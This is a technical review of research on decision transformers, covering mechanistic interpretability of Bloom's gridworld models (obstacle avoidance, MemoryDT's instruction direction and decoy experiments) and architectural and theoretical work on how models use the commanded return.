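### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

Because the embedding barely reacts to obstacles, something else has to stop the agent, and the ablation points to head 1. Bloom's account of how it does so has three steps:

1. An object in front of the agent lowers head 1's attention to the return token, so the head attends more to the state.
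2. From the state, head 1 copies a signal that lowers the score for moving forward when the object code in front is high. By attending less to the return, it also passes on less of the return's push forward.
3. The MLP amplifies the result enough to overcome the state embedding.

The weights behind step 1 are −0.244 for the object code in front and −0.217 for the color code. If they multiply the return, as the derivation above implies, an obstacle adds −1.90 to a and an empty square adds −0.24. At a return of 0.90, the obstacle therefore shifts attention toward the state and applies the brake. At −1 the sign flips, so attention shifts toward the return and the brake weakens, which fits the table of behaviors. At 0 the term is zero, so avoidance there must depend on the constant b or on other parts of the network. In Bloom's table the model avoids obstacles at 0, but in his discussion of the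 ablation it does so only above roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

For step 2, the weights on the forward score are −0.864 for the object code and 0.168 for the color code. If head 1 attended only to the state, an obstacle in front would lower the forward score by 4.85 and a wall by 0.89, so the head's effect is strong where the embedding's is weak. But the green square would lower the score by 6.74, so head 1 should discourage moving forward more there than at an obstacle, even at a return of 0.90, when the model does enter the green square. The embedding favors the green square over an obstacle by 1.28, while head 1 favors the obstacle by 1.90. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is for forward over right and the second is for forward alone. Still, the square in front does not seem enough to explain why the agent stops for obstacles but enters the green square. Other squares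 could supply the difference, because the green square always has the walls of the corner around it.

Step 3 is the least well understood. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* notes that an MLP's activation function breaks the linear path from a head to the output. One can multiply out a head's weights as far as the MLP's neurons, but the neurons' outputs also depend on everything else that reaches them. Bloom saw the MLP amplify the heads in the cases he examined, but he had not yet compared the MLP's weights with those of the heads.

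### A table of reactions

Bloom sums up the model as a set of trigrams, combinations of a return and a feature of the state that trigger an action. For example, a high return with an obstacle ahead triggers a turn, as does a low return with a green square ahead. The term comes from Elhage and colleagues, who found that one-layer transformers without MLPs amount to large tables in which pairs of an earlier token and the present one make certain next tokens more likely. Such tables have characteristic faults. In one of their examples, a head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The decision transformer has a similar fault, in that it has difficulty braking for balls without also braking for the green square, although this comes from the numbering of objects.

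On this reading, the commanded return selects a behavior, and each behavior is a reactive rule about what lies nearby. The return and the state together determine the action, but nothing in the analysis resembles a distance to the green square or a number of steps remaining. A commenter described a clearer case, in which he trained a similar model on a mixture of recordings from a competent agent and from random play. The model reproduced the competent agent's moves at a return of 1 and chose uniformly among the actions at a return of 0.

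The behavioral evidence for this reading is stronger than the evidence for the circuit. Changing the return while the obstacle stays in front changes the action, and poor calibration at intermediate returns is expected if the model has learned only a few responses. The evidence for the circuit comes from hand-picked situations and linear attribution, and Bloom wrote that he did not "consider any of this rigorous evidence". He had also tuned the training to make the model interpretable, and he could not explain some of its habits, such as a tendency to travel clockwise. He listed causal scrubbing as future work in his documentation. This method replaces every activation that should not matter if an explanation is correct and checks whether the behavior persists, so it would have tested whether the three steps account for obstacle avoidance.

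With a single attention layer, neither head can use the other's output, so the network cannot compute a subgoal from the return and then use that subgoal to direct its attention. Its context is one time step, so it cannot retain a plan or information about a square that has passed out of view. The green square was always in the same corner, so the experiments cannot distinguish an agent that heads for the green square from one that heads for the corner. Planning would also have improved performance little, because the game rewards good reactions to nearby objects. The absence of planning here is therefore weak evidence about decision transformers with more layers, longer contexts or harder tasks.

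## Instruction and commanded return in a three-layer decision transformer

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, has a context of nine time steps and three layers, so unlike the one-layer model, it could compute a subgoal in one layer and use it in the next. It also has two kinds of target: a key or a ball at the start of each episode determines where the agent should go, and the commanded return determines whether it should succeed. The right action also depends on the layout of the maze.

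### The task and the recordings

MemoryDT plays another Minigrid game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object, then goes down a narrow hallway to a fork with an object at each end. It succeeds if it goes to the object that matches the first one. Bloom calls the first object the instruction and the other two the targets. The agent earns 0 if it reaches the wrong target or runs out of time, and the reward for success shrinks with time by the same formula as in Dynamic Obstacles.

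The fastest route takes six steps: four forward, a turn, and one more forward. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, give the best possible return as 0.892, which matches the formula's result for six steps out of 50.

Only the instruction and the order of the targets change between episodes, so there are four cases:

| Instruction | Left target | Right target | Turn at return 0.892 | Turn at return 0 |
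|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left | Right |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right | Left |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right | Left |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left | Right |

At a high return, this rule is an exclusive-or: changing the instruction reverses the correct turn, and so does swapping the targets. Commanding a return of 0 reverses it again. (The agent could also earn 0 by wasting time, but the table shows the direct way to fail.)

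A weighted sum of the inputs can't implement such a rule. Changing the instruction from ball to key would have to raise the score for turning left in one layout and lower it in the other, but in a weighted sum this change shifts the score by the same amount in both layouts. Some nonlinear part of the network therefore has to combine the instruction with the layout.

To make the training data, Bloom trained an agent with PPO until it reliably solved the task and then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third of them at a sampling temperature of 1 and the rest at 5. The sampling code divides the agent's action scores z by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

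p(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

If left scores 5 points more than right, the agent chooses left about 148 times as often as right at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 5. The noisier episodes included failures and some cases in which the agent strayed and recovered. MemoryDT therefore learned from both competent and erratic play.

The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, eight attention heads per layer and over a million parameters. Its context holds 26 tokens (nine returns, nine observations and eight actions), from which it predicts the ninth action. On the direct route, the agent sees the instruction only in its first observation and has to turn four steps later, so attention must carry the instruction forward to the turn.

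### One direction for many views of the instruction

Each square in the agent's 7 × 7 view has 20 yes-or-no inputs for the object, its color and its state, and each input has its own learned vector. The embedding of an observation is the sum of the vectors for whatever is present:

O = Σ I(i, j, c) f(i, j, c)

Here I is 1 if property c is present at column i and row j and 0 otherwise, and f is the vector for that property at that position. This encoding removes the arbitrary object numbers that caused trouble in the one-layer model, but it doesn't connect a key on one square with a key on another. At the start, the instruction is directly to the agent's left. If the agent turns around at the end of the hallway, the same object appears four squares ahead and one to the right. The model has to learn from the recordings that these two views mean the same thing.

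The model seems to represent its instruction along a single direction. Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of the learned vectors and found a cluster for keys and balls on squares where the agent might see the instruction. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to this cluster alone. The first two components explained 85 percent of the variance. The first explained 60 percent and separated keys from balls regardless of their position. Bloom and Bailey took it as the model's instruction direction, but they could not find a clear meaning for the second.

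Bloom and Bailey describe the analysis as covering six vectors. Six unrelated vectors of similar length would spread their variance fairly evenly over five components, so two components would explain only a little over 40 percent. The 85 percent is well above that, but they chose these vectors because the vectors were already clustered, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

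The layout of the targets has no such common direction. A similar analysis found two components that together explain 84 percent of the variance, one for the targets as seen from the start and one for the targets as seen from the end of the hallway. The later experiments changed only the instruction.

### Fooling the model with decoys

Because an observation's embedding is a sum, its component along the instruction direction v is also a sum:

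O·v = Σ I(i, j, c) f(i, j, c)·v

Keys and balls contribute to this total with opposite signs, so if the model reads the instruction from it, balls added on other squares should cancel a key on the usual square. Bloom and Bailey tested this prediction by editing the first observation and measuring the score for left minus the score for right when the agent reached the fork. They compared the original observation with four edited versions. One swapped the instruction for the other object. The other three kept the instruction and added a decoy of the opposite kind at one position, at a second position, or at both.

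*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* measures the effect of decoys the same way as in activation patching, where a score of 1 means as large a change as swapping the instruction itself. It reports that two decoys together mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with a maximum of 0.92. With both decoys present, the model behaved almost as if it had seen the opposite instruction, although no training episode contained such a scene.

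The effects of single decoys were less predictable. In about half the cases, each decoy had roughly half the effect of the pair, as expected if the effects simply added. In others, one decoy did almost nothing. For example, when the instruction was a ball, the ball was on the left and the return was 0, a key at one position produced 0.43 of the pair's effect and a key at the other produced only 0.03. The embeddings are summed, but the layers that process them are nonlinear, so the change in the action need not be additive.

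Bloom and Bailey then changed the component along the instruction direction without adding any objects, much as other researchers had moved the goal inside a maze-solving network. When they plotted the left-right difference against the strength of this component, the curves closely resembled those from the decoy experiment. The decoys had shifted the component less than a real change of instruction did, which may explain why their effect fell short of 1. These results are good evidence that the decoys work through the instruction direction rather than by disrupting the model in general.

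The same decoys worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same recordings. In some cases, two decoys changed its preference more than swapping the instruction did. Bloom and Bailey acknowledge that this is unsurprising because the two models are so similar. The result makes it less likely that the effect was an accident of one training run, but both models could have learned the same quirk from the shared data.

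### The layout where the flip fails

Reversing the instruction direction often reversed the preferred turn, but not at a return of 0.892 in the layout labeled "Key-Ball", presumably with a key on the left and a ball on the right. Bloom and Bailey concluded that the model does not quite implement the exclusive-or, and left finding out why to future work.

Bloom's earlier *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes an odd behavior that may explain this. In three of the four cases, MemoryDT at a high return walks to the fork, turns toward the matching target and goes forward. In the fourth case, where the instruction is a key, with a key on the left and a ball on the right, the model has no clear preference at the fork at a return of about 0.9. If the agent takes the most probable action each time, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction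 back into view, then turns right again and goes to the key.

Three right turns amount to one left turn. At the fork in this layout, a right turn can begin either a walk to the ball or a look back followed by a walk to the key, so the difference between the scores for left and right can't distinguish them. Bloom's patching figures fit this explanation. With the key as the instruction, the left-right difference was −0.066, almost even. When he changed the instruction to a ball, it became −8.275, a strong preference for right. The instruction therefore has a large effect, but changing it from ball to key only removes the preference for right and doesn't create one for left.

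Bloom labels the run with the difference of −0.066 as having a commanded return of 0, but he also reports that at 0 the model turns right in this case 88 percent of the time, which is far from even. He describes the −8.275 as a preference for failing, but turning right toward a ball is a success when the instruction is a ball. An accidental swap of the labels for high and low returns would explain both problems.

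The first observation was still in the model's context when it looked back, so the model was not missing that information, even though the behavior resembles a search for it. The 88 percent result also shows that the model uses the instruction to choose the losing side at a return of 0. It may have looked back at high returns because the recorded agent did so. Comparing the model with the recorded agent would test this, and Bloom planned such a comparison.

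### What the commanded return changes

A commanded return of 0 reverses the agent's turn on the fixed routine, so it walks to the wrong object. It also makes the model's choices much less certain, especially once the agent has left the routine. The model then gives some probability to actions such as "drop" and "done", which are useless in this game and never favored at a commanded return of 0.90.

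Failing doesn't require these useless actions, which come from the training data. The recorded agent had earned a bonus for varied behavior and had learned to collect it with actions that did little harm, and sampling at a temperature of 5 made such actions more common. An episode with a return of 0 probably came from the erratic player, so a model trained to predict recorded actions should imitate that player when the return token is 0. Bloom notes that the return doesn't fully identify the player, since the erratic player sometimes succeeded. The second effect of the return is therefore to select a behavior. The first is harder to classify because the return has to be combined with the instruction and the layout to give the correct turn.

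Bloom also looked at how the return affects attention. In one head of the first layer, at a return of 0.90, the observation and action tokens attended to the first observation and not to the return tokens. When he set the return to 0, the observation tokens still did this, but later return and action tokens attended to the return token of the seventh time step. This large change on the attention map could affect the action only if heads in later layers carried its effects to the last observation token, because the model predicts its action from that token and the observation tokens' attention in this head changed little. The map doesn't show whether later heads did this.

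Patching gave a more direct but puzzling result. As in Dynamic Obstacles, the same return appears at every time step, so Bloom had to change all the return tokens together to keep the input realistic. He used the exceptional case again, and changing the return moved the left-right difference from −0.066 to −5.096. When he patched individual components between the two runs, the output of the second layer's MLP restored 0.87 of the difference, while that of the third layer's MLP restored none. Bloom wrote that he might have made a mistake somewhere.

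The two numbers are compatible because the residual stream is a sum, so the second MLP's output reaches the action scores directly as well as through the third layer. If most of the return's effect takes the direct path, patching the third MLP will do little. The second MLP would then be where information about the return, perhaps already combined with the instruction, becomes a preference for one turn over the other. But this explanation rests on a single case, the one where the left-right difference is hardest to interpret.

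In the same post, Bloom said he would explain the attention patterns in the next one. The next post, Bloom and Bailey's *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, dealt with the instruction instead and again postponed analyzing the return. It mentions unpublished results suggesting that the model detects "discrete ranges" of the return, which would fit a model that sorts returns into a few categories and has a behavior for each.

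The promised analysis seems never to have appeared. Bloom wrote in a grant update on Manifund, a funding platform, that attempts to trace the model's circuits before the October 2023 post had produced several negative results, partly because the processing was distributed. He had since moved on to studying language models with sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a network's activations into interpretable features. The posts listed under Bloom's name up to June 2026 include no further part of the series. Bailey's list of his projects, *Research*, includes only the 2023 post, and ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has nothing by Bloom on decision transformers.

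Later work has studied memory in other agents in more depth. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) found subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16 percent of the agent's parameters, and used them to edit its behavior with an average success rate of 90 percent. But DreamerV3 does not take a commanded return, so this work does not show how an agent represents one.

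### Which claims the results support

Both targets are inputs, so the first claim, that a researcher can read them from the activations, is trivially true. The instruction direction is a less trivial case, because the model had to learn that objects on different squares can carry the same instruction. But the direction only records what the agent saw and contains no information about where the matching target is.

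For the instruction, the decoys and the direct intervention establish the second claim, that changing the activations changes the action. Changing the commanded return in the input clearly affects behavior too, but the only evidence from inside the network is the patching result that Bloom doubted.

The third claim, that the network combines the target with the state, also has support. The same change to the instruction direction favors a left turn in some combinations of layout and return and a right turn in others, so the direction represents the instruction rather than a decision to turn. The experiments do not show how the network combines instruction, layout and return. Each has two values, which gives only eight combinations, and all of them could occur in the recordings. A network that had memorized a separate response to each combination would pass the same tests as one that had learned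 a general rule. Some of the curves relating the instruction direction to the action look S-shaped and others nearly straight, and Bloom and Bailey thought this might indicate different mechanisms for different cases.

None of the experiments supports the fourth claim, that the network computes future steps, and one observation counts against it. Bloom could control the agent from the keyboard and watch what the model would do next. Once the agent had turned at the fork, the model went forward whether or not it had preferred that turn, except in the look-back case. A model that computed the result of its next step should turn around when the agent faces the wrong target and the commanded return is high. However, a wrong turn is typical of the erratic player, and Bloom suspected that making the agent depart from its routine leads the model to imitate that player. The step forward may therefore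 be an accurate prediction of what the erratic player would do.

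## How much of the network the commanded return needs

Bloom did not determine which route the commanded return takes through MemoryDT. Another way to study the return's role is to build a model in which it can take only one route and see whether the model performs worse. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Decoupled Decision Transformer, in which the return bypasses the transformer and adjusts only the final output. The model scored at least as well as the standard decision transformer on the benchmarks tested.

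### What past returns add

Successive returns-to-go differ only by a reward, so the older ones in a decision transformer's context add only past rewards: the list R_{t−k+1}, …, R_t contains the same information as R_t and the rewards r_{t−k+1}, …, r_{t−1}. In the earlier example with a commanded return of 6, the model receives returns-to-go of 6, 4 and 4, which are equivalent to the latest value, 4, and the rewards of 2 and 0 that the agent has already earned.

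If the agent sees the full state, past rewards can't help it choose, because the present state already contains everything that affects what happens next. If it sees only part of the state, it has to infer the rest from its history. The standard theory summarizes this inference in a belief state b, which gives a probability to each possible hidden state and changes with each new observation:

b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ O(o_t | s′, a_t) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_t) b_t(s)

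T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation. The reward does not appear in the equation, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a model needs past observations and actions but only the latest return.

The conclusion depends on leaving the reward out of that formula. Suppose two doors look identical and only one gives a reward. The reward from the last visit is then the only way to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such cases and would add the reward to the observation. They also grant that returns that are redundant in theory can make learning easier when nearly identical observations lead to very different rewards.

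### One scale and one shift

The transformer in the decoupled model receives 2k tokens instead of 3k, only observations and actions. The return comes in after the last layer, through adaptive layer normalization (adaLN), a technique from image generation. Ordinary layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. In adaLN, the scale and shift depend on the return:

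adaLN(x, R) = (1 + γ(R)) ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β(R)

Here x is the final hidden state, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A single linear layer maps one number to the 2 × 128 values of γ and β. Its weights start at zero, so the return has no effect until training changes them. A small network then turns the result into an action.

As a made-up example with two coordinates, let γ(R) = (0.5R, −0.5R) and β(R) = (0.2R, 0), and ignore ε.

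| Hidden state x | Normalized | Output at R = 0 | Output at R = 1 | Output at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.3, 0.5) | (−1.6, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.7, −0.5) | (2.4, 0) |

Raising the return from 0 to 1 lowers the first coordinate by 0.3 in the first state and raises it by 0.7 in the second. The effect of the return therefore depends on the state, even though the return is not an input to the transformer. In any one state, changing the return moves the output along a straight line, and the transformer determines where that line starts and which way it points.

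Such a model cannot use the return to direct attention, or to compute a subgoal in one layer for use in the next, because the return affects the transformer only through the earlier actions it influenced. The transformer therefore cannot run a search in which the target determines which futures are predicted. It could still plan in principle, by predicting the outcomes of several actions before the return selects one of them.

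### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues tested the model on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that have to move forward. The "medium" recordings come from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" from an equal mixture of that policy and an expert. A score of 100 matches an expert. The masked model in the table is a standard decision transformer that cannot attend to any return token except the latest.

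| Recordings | Standard | Masked | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
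| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |

The average rises from 75.0 to 82.6, but almost half of the total gain comes from Hopper's medium recordings. On HalfCheetah's medium recordings, the half-point gain is within the margin of error.

Masking the old returns changes no score by more than 1.5 points. This fits the argument that they are redundant, but it also suggests that the redundancy does little harm, although Wang and colleagues describe it as damaging. Most of the improvement must come from how the latest return enters the decoupled model, or from taking the return tokens out of the sequence entirely. (The masked model may also not be a perfect control. If each earlier observation could still attend to its own return, old returns could reach the latest observation through it.)

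Replacing the conditioner's single linear layer with two layers and a nonlinearity did not help. The score fell from 99.4 to 90.3 on Hopper's medium recordings and barely changed on HalfCheetah's, from 43.0 to 42.9. Wang and colleagues report this comparison for only those two datasets. It suggests the model doesn't need a complicated function of the return, at least at the returns they commanded.

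They also tried 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. All three models scored 0.93. The return-to-go stays constant until the 128 tile appears, so past returns only repeat the latest one, and masking them should make no difference. The recordings mix a random player with an expert, so a model could do well here by using the return only to choose which player to imitate.

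An even simpler model supports the view that these robot tasks require little processing of the return. Emmons and colleagues trained a small multilayer perceptron on just the current state and the desired return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it matches the decision transformer on most of the D4RL locomotion datasets. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger gap, with an average score of 71.7 for the perceptron and 76.4 for the decision transformer.

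None of these scores measures whether a model achieves the return it is commanded to. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, uses one fixed commanded return per task, such as 7,200 for Hopper, and states that this starting value is generally higher than the theoretical maximum return. Kim and colleagues tried six commanded returns per task, up to 20 times the usual value on the locomotion tasks, and reported the best score. In these experiments, the commanded return works as a setting to tune for performance. A model that ignored it and always played as well as it could would score just as highly.

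### When the return has to enter early

The follow-up compares adding the return before the transformer with adding it afterward. Adding it afterward worked much better on the locomotion tasks. But its locomotion scores are identical to those of the decoupled model, so they are not an independent replication.

The results were different on Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand handles a pen, a hammer or a door. AdaLN failed there, and Wang and colleagues instead used cross-attention, which lets the states and the sequence of returns interact across time steps. In all four versions they tried, early entry averaged 2.7 to 9.5 points higher than late entry. The differences were largest on lower-quality recordings, half of which an imitating network had produced. For the version with the best average, moving the return from early to late cut the hammer score from 43.1 to 8.5 and the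 door score from 21.5 to 7.7. On human demonstrations, the same change lowered scores by at most about 4 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that small changes in state on Adroit can cause large jumps in reward, and that the sequence of returns reveals these jumps. They had allowed for this exception in the redundancy argument. Early entry may therefore help because the transformer uses the returns as a record of past events, rather than because it processes the target more deeply.

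The main Adroit average of 53.1, compared with 32.2 for the standard model, uses the score of the best version on each task. The best single version averaged 48.3.

### Models that neglect the return

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tested whether decision transformers earn the return the user commands. They trained a standard one on recordings of a four-legged robot called Ant and commanded a range of returns. For every target, the return-to-go (the target minus the reward collected so far) fell in a nearly straight line to well below zero by the end of the episode. It would have ended at about zero if the agent had earned the commanded return. The agent kept collecting reward at much the same rate however little of the target remained.

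They suspected that attention was the cause. In the first layer, the state token that predicts the action attended mostly to other state tokens, which left very little attention for the return tokens. Kim and colleagues had seen a similar dip in attention to the return tokens in a model trained on Hopper's medium dataset.

Tanaka and colleagues therefore designed a model that can't ignore the return. Like the decoupled model, it takes the returns out of the main sequence, but it brings them back in every layer, in two ways. One is an extra attention step that can attend only to return tokens. If z is the output of this step and x is the state or action vector, the model computes

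x + (1 + λ) ⊙ z

where λ is a learned linear function of both x and z. The other is a scale and shift like the decoupled model's, applied after every sublayer instead of once at the end.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the average gap between commanded and achieved returns at seven targets, spaced evenly from the bottom 5 percent to the top 5 percent of the recorded returns. They scaled returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On Ant's medium-replay recordings, the gap shrank from 23.2 to 3.5. It fell by 44.6 percent across twelve locomotion datasets and by 65.5 percent across four Atari games. The paper's introduction gives different percentages, but its detailed results agree better with these. On HalfCheetah's medium recordings, the gap only fell from 36.9 to 36.3, which they attribute to the very uneven spread of returns in the data.

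Removing parts of the new model shows which changes mattered. The table gives the gap on the medium-replay recordings as a fraction of the standard model's gap.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Return-only attention, without λ | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Return-only attention, with λ | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
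| Scale and shift only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In the second row, all the attention in the extra step goes to returns, yet the gap shrank by only 1 to 26 percent. This suggests that a shortage of attention is not the whole problem. Adding λ, which lets the state and the return together determine how strongly the return counts, helped much more on Ant and HalfCheetah. The scale and shift alone did better than either form of attention on all four robots. On Atari, attention with λ did at least as well as the scale and shift, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the long delays between actions and rewards. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

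The decoupled model uses essentially the same scale and shift that did so well here, but Wang and colleagues applied it only once, late in the network, and didn't test it on a range of target returns. It is therefore unclear whether a single late adjustment is enough to make the agent achieve the return it is asked for, as well as score highly. Running the decoupled model on Tanaka and colleagues' seven target returns would answer this.

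### What standard decision transformers do

The decoupled model's success does not show that standard decision transformers also use the return late in the network and in a simple way. The two architectures can solve the same task differently, and in Bloom's one-layer model the return also helped determine where the heads attended.

Attention maps are weak evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues averaged attention over the first 1,000 steps of play in Hopper and HalfCheetah. The standard model's attention was scattered over its whole context, while the decoupled model's was concentrated on recent steps, as one would expect in tasks where the current state is enough to choose an action. They infer that removing the returns freed attention for more useful tokens. But the masked model also could not attend to old returns, and its performance barely improved.

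The maps also don't show what a head copies, and Tanaka and colleagues examined only the first layer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that averaging attention across heads is an unreliable measure of a token's influence in language models. They instead use ablations to learn how much weight to give each head, and one could apply the same method to return tokens.

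Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test on Hopper's medium recordings by replacing the returns with zeros at run time. The standard model's performance fell only slightly, while that of their own model, which replaces attention with filters over the present and previous steps, fell by more than 40 percent. So the standard model seems to make little use of the return on this dataset, where the decoupled model gained the most. Zero is an awkward substitute, though, because a model may treat it as a command to earn nothing more. On the same dataset, Kim and colleagues' model scored 92.5 and Tanaka and colleagues' model scored 93.7, against about 68 for the standard model. These gains could come from the return having more influence, but the redesigned models differ from the standard one in other ways too.

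Chen and colleagues' results in Pong and two locomotion tasks show that decision transformers do not always neglect the commanded return. The training data probably explains part of the difference. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) reports that decision transformers often miss targets in ranges where the training data contains few recordings. The experiments in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* and the other redesign papers cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture unless they also vary the data.

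*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) shifts every return token in the context by the same amount, which is a cleaner test of sensitivity because it changes the target but not the past rewards that the tokens imply. To find which layers use the return, a researcher could also block attention to the return tokens one layer at a time in a trained standard model. If the model responded to these shifts just as before with attention blocked in every layer but the last, it would be using the return late, as the decoupled model does.

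## The commanded return and the model's own estimate of value

A decision transformer can score well even if the commanded return enters only at the last layer, and some decision transformers barely respond to the commanded return at all. Neither finding shows whether the network also forms its own estimate of what return is realistic. Suppose a user commands 90 points from a position where the maximum possible is 40. The network might represent in some way that 40 is the limit, or it might just output whatever action tended to accompany a return of 90 in its training data.

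### What ideal training produces

The loss rewards the network for predicting the recorded actions. With unlimited data and capacity, its output would match how often each action occurs in the recordings at moments with the same state and the same return-to-go. Bayes' rule breaks this frequency into parts:

P(a | s, R) = μ(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here μ(a | s) is how often the recorded players chose action a in state s, P(R | s, a) is how often the return R followed that choice, and P(R | s) is how often R followed from s overall. For a decision transformer, s includes the earlier steps in the context. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive this formula in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it for continuous returns.

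P(R | s) is the same for every action, so the ideal model takes the recorded players' habits and reweights them by the return likelihood, P(R | s, a). It acts as if it knew how likely each action makes each return, at least relative to the other actions. The expected value of an action is a different quantity, the average of the possible returns weighted by their likelihoods:

Q(s, a) = Σ_R R · P(R | s, a)

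This average does not appear in the formula for the ideal model, and neither does any preference for higher returns.

Suppose the recorded players took a safe action half the time and a risky one the other half. The safe action always gives a return of 4, while the risky one gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so their expected returns are 4 and 1.

| Commanded return | Likelihood after safe action | Likelihood after risky action | Ideal model's action | Average return |
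|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | Risky | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Safe | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Risky | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | – |

Commanding 10 earns an average return of 1, the same as commanding 0. Commanding 4 earns the most. For a command of 7, the formula divides zero by zero because no recorded episode returned 7, and a real network's action would depend on how it generalizes from other returns.

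The ideal model doesn't need the expected value at all. If the risky action paid 10 nine times out of ten, its expected value would rise from 1 to 9, but every action in the table would stay the same, because a return of 10 would still come only from the risky action. Training on this choice alone gives the network no reason to represent the odds. (Goal embeddings raise the same issue, since a vector can keep enough to choose the action without keeping enough to compute the value.)

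When both actions can produce the commanded return, the model's choice depends on each action's odds of producing it and on how often the players chose that action. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a good action yields a return of 1 nine times out of ten, but the players choose it only one time in ten. A bad action yields 1 one time in ten, and the players choose it the rest of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of all successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). At a command of 1, the ideal model picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although the good action averages 0.9. The only other possible return is 0, and commanding it lowers the average further.

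### Luck in the recordings

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace such failures to episodes that earned their return by chance. In the first gamble, every episode with a return of 10 shows the risky action succeeding. The model learns what to do at a commanded return of 10 only from these episodes, which leave out the nine in ten cases where the same action earned nothing.

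Paster and colleagues prove that an ideal model can reliably achieve a target from its recordings only if the target gives no information about the environment's chance events beyond what the actions already give. A return of 4 meets this condition, but a return of 10 does not, because knowing it raises the probability that the gamble succeeded from 0.1 to 1.

Their own gambling task has three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two lose on average. Among the recordings that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble that averages −2.5. An ideal model commanded to earn 1 therefore averages

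(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The best average that a trained decision transformer reached was −0.02, while Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates expected values, reached the maximum of 1.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, changes the return labels. It groups the recorded trajectories so that a trajectory's group helps predict the player's actions but not the environment's next state. It then trains a decision transformer on each group's average return instead of the individual returns. In the first gamble, safe episodes would get the label 4 and risky ones the label 1, so no episode would link the risky action to a return of 10. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and 0.81 on the puzzle 2048. The ordinary decision transformer scored 0.80 on Connect Four and 0.57 on 2048. Wang and colleagues' standard model scored higher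 on their version of 2048, so the size of the disadvantage depends on the setup.

ESPER computes expected values outside the policy, before the policy's training begins. Its success therefore doesn't show that the policy estimates them.

Robot simulations and Atari games mostly hide the problem because they are nearly deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target falls by each reward received, the ideal model's average return satisfies

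commanded return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

where H is the number of steps. At any state and action, the reward or next state departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε. From every starting state, the recordings contain the commanded return with probability at least α. If ε is 0 and the recordings contain the commanded return, the ideal model does not fall short.

A small ε does not guarantee a small shortfall, because a return that occurs only through luck also has a small α. In the first gamble, with payoffs divided by 10, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The bound is 2.2, which is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1. The actual shortfall at the highest command is 0.9.

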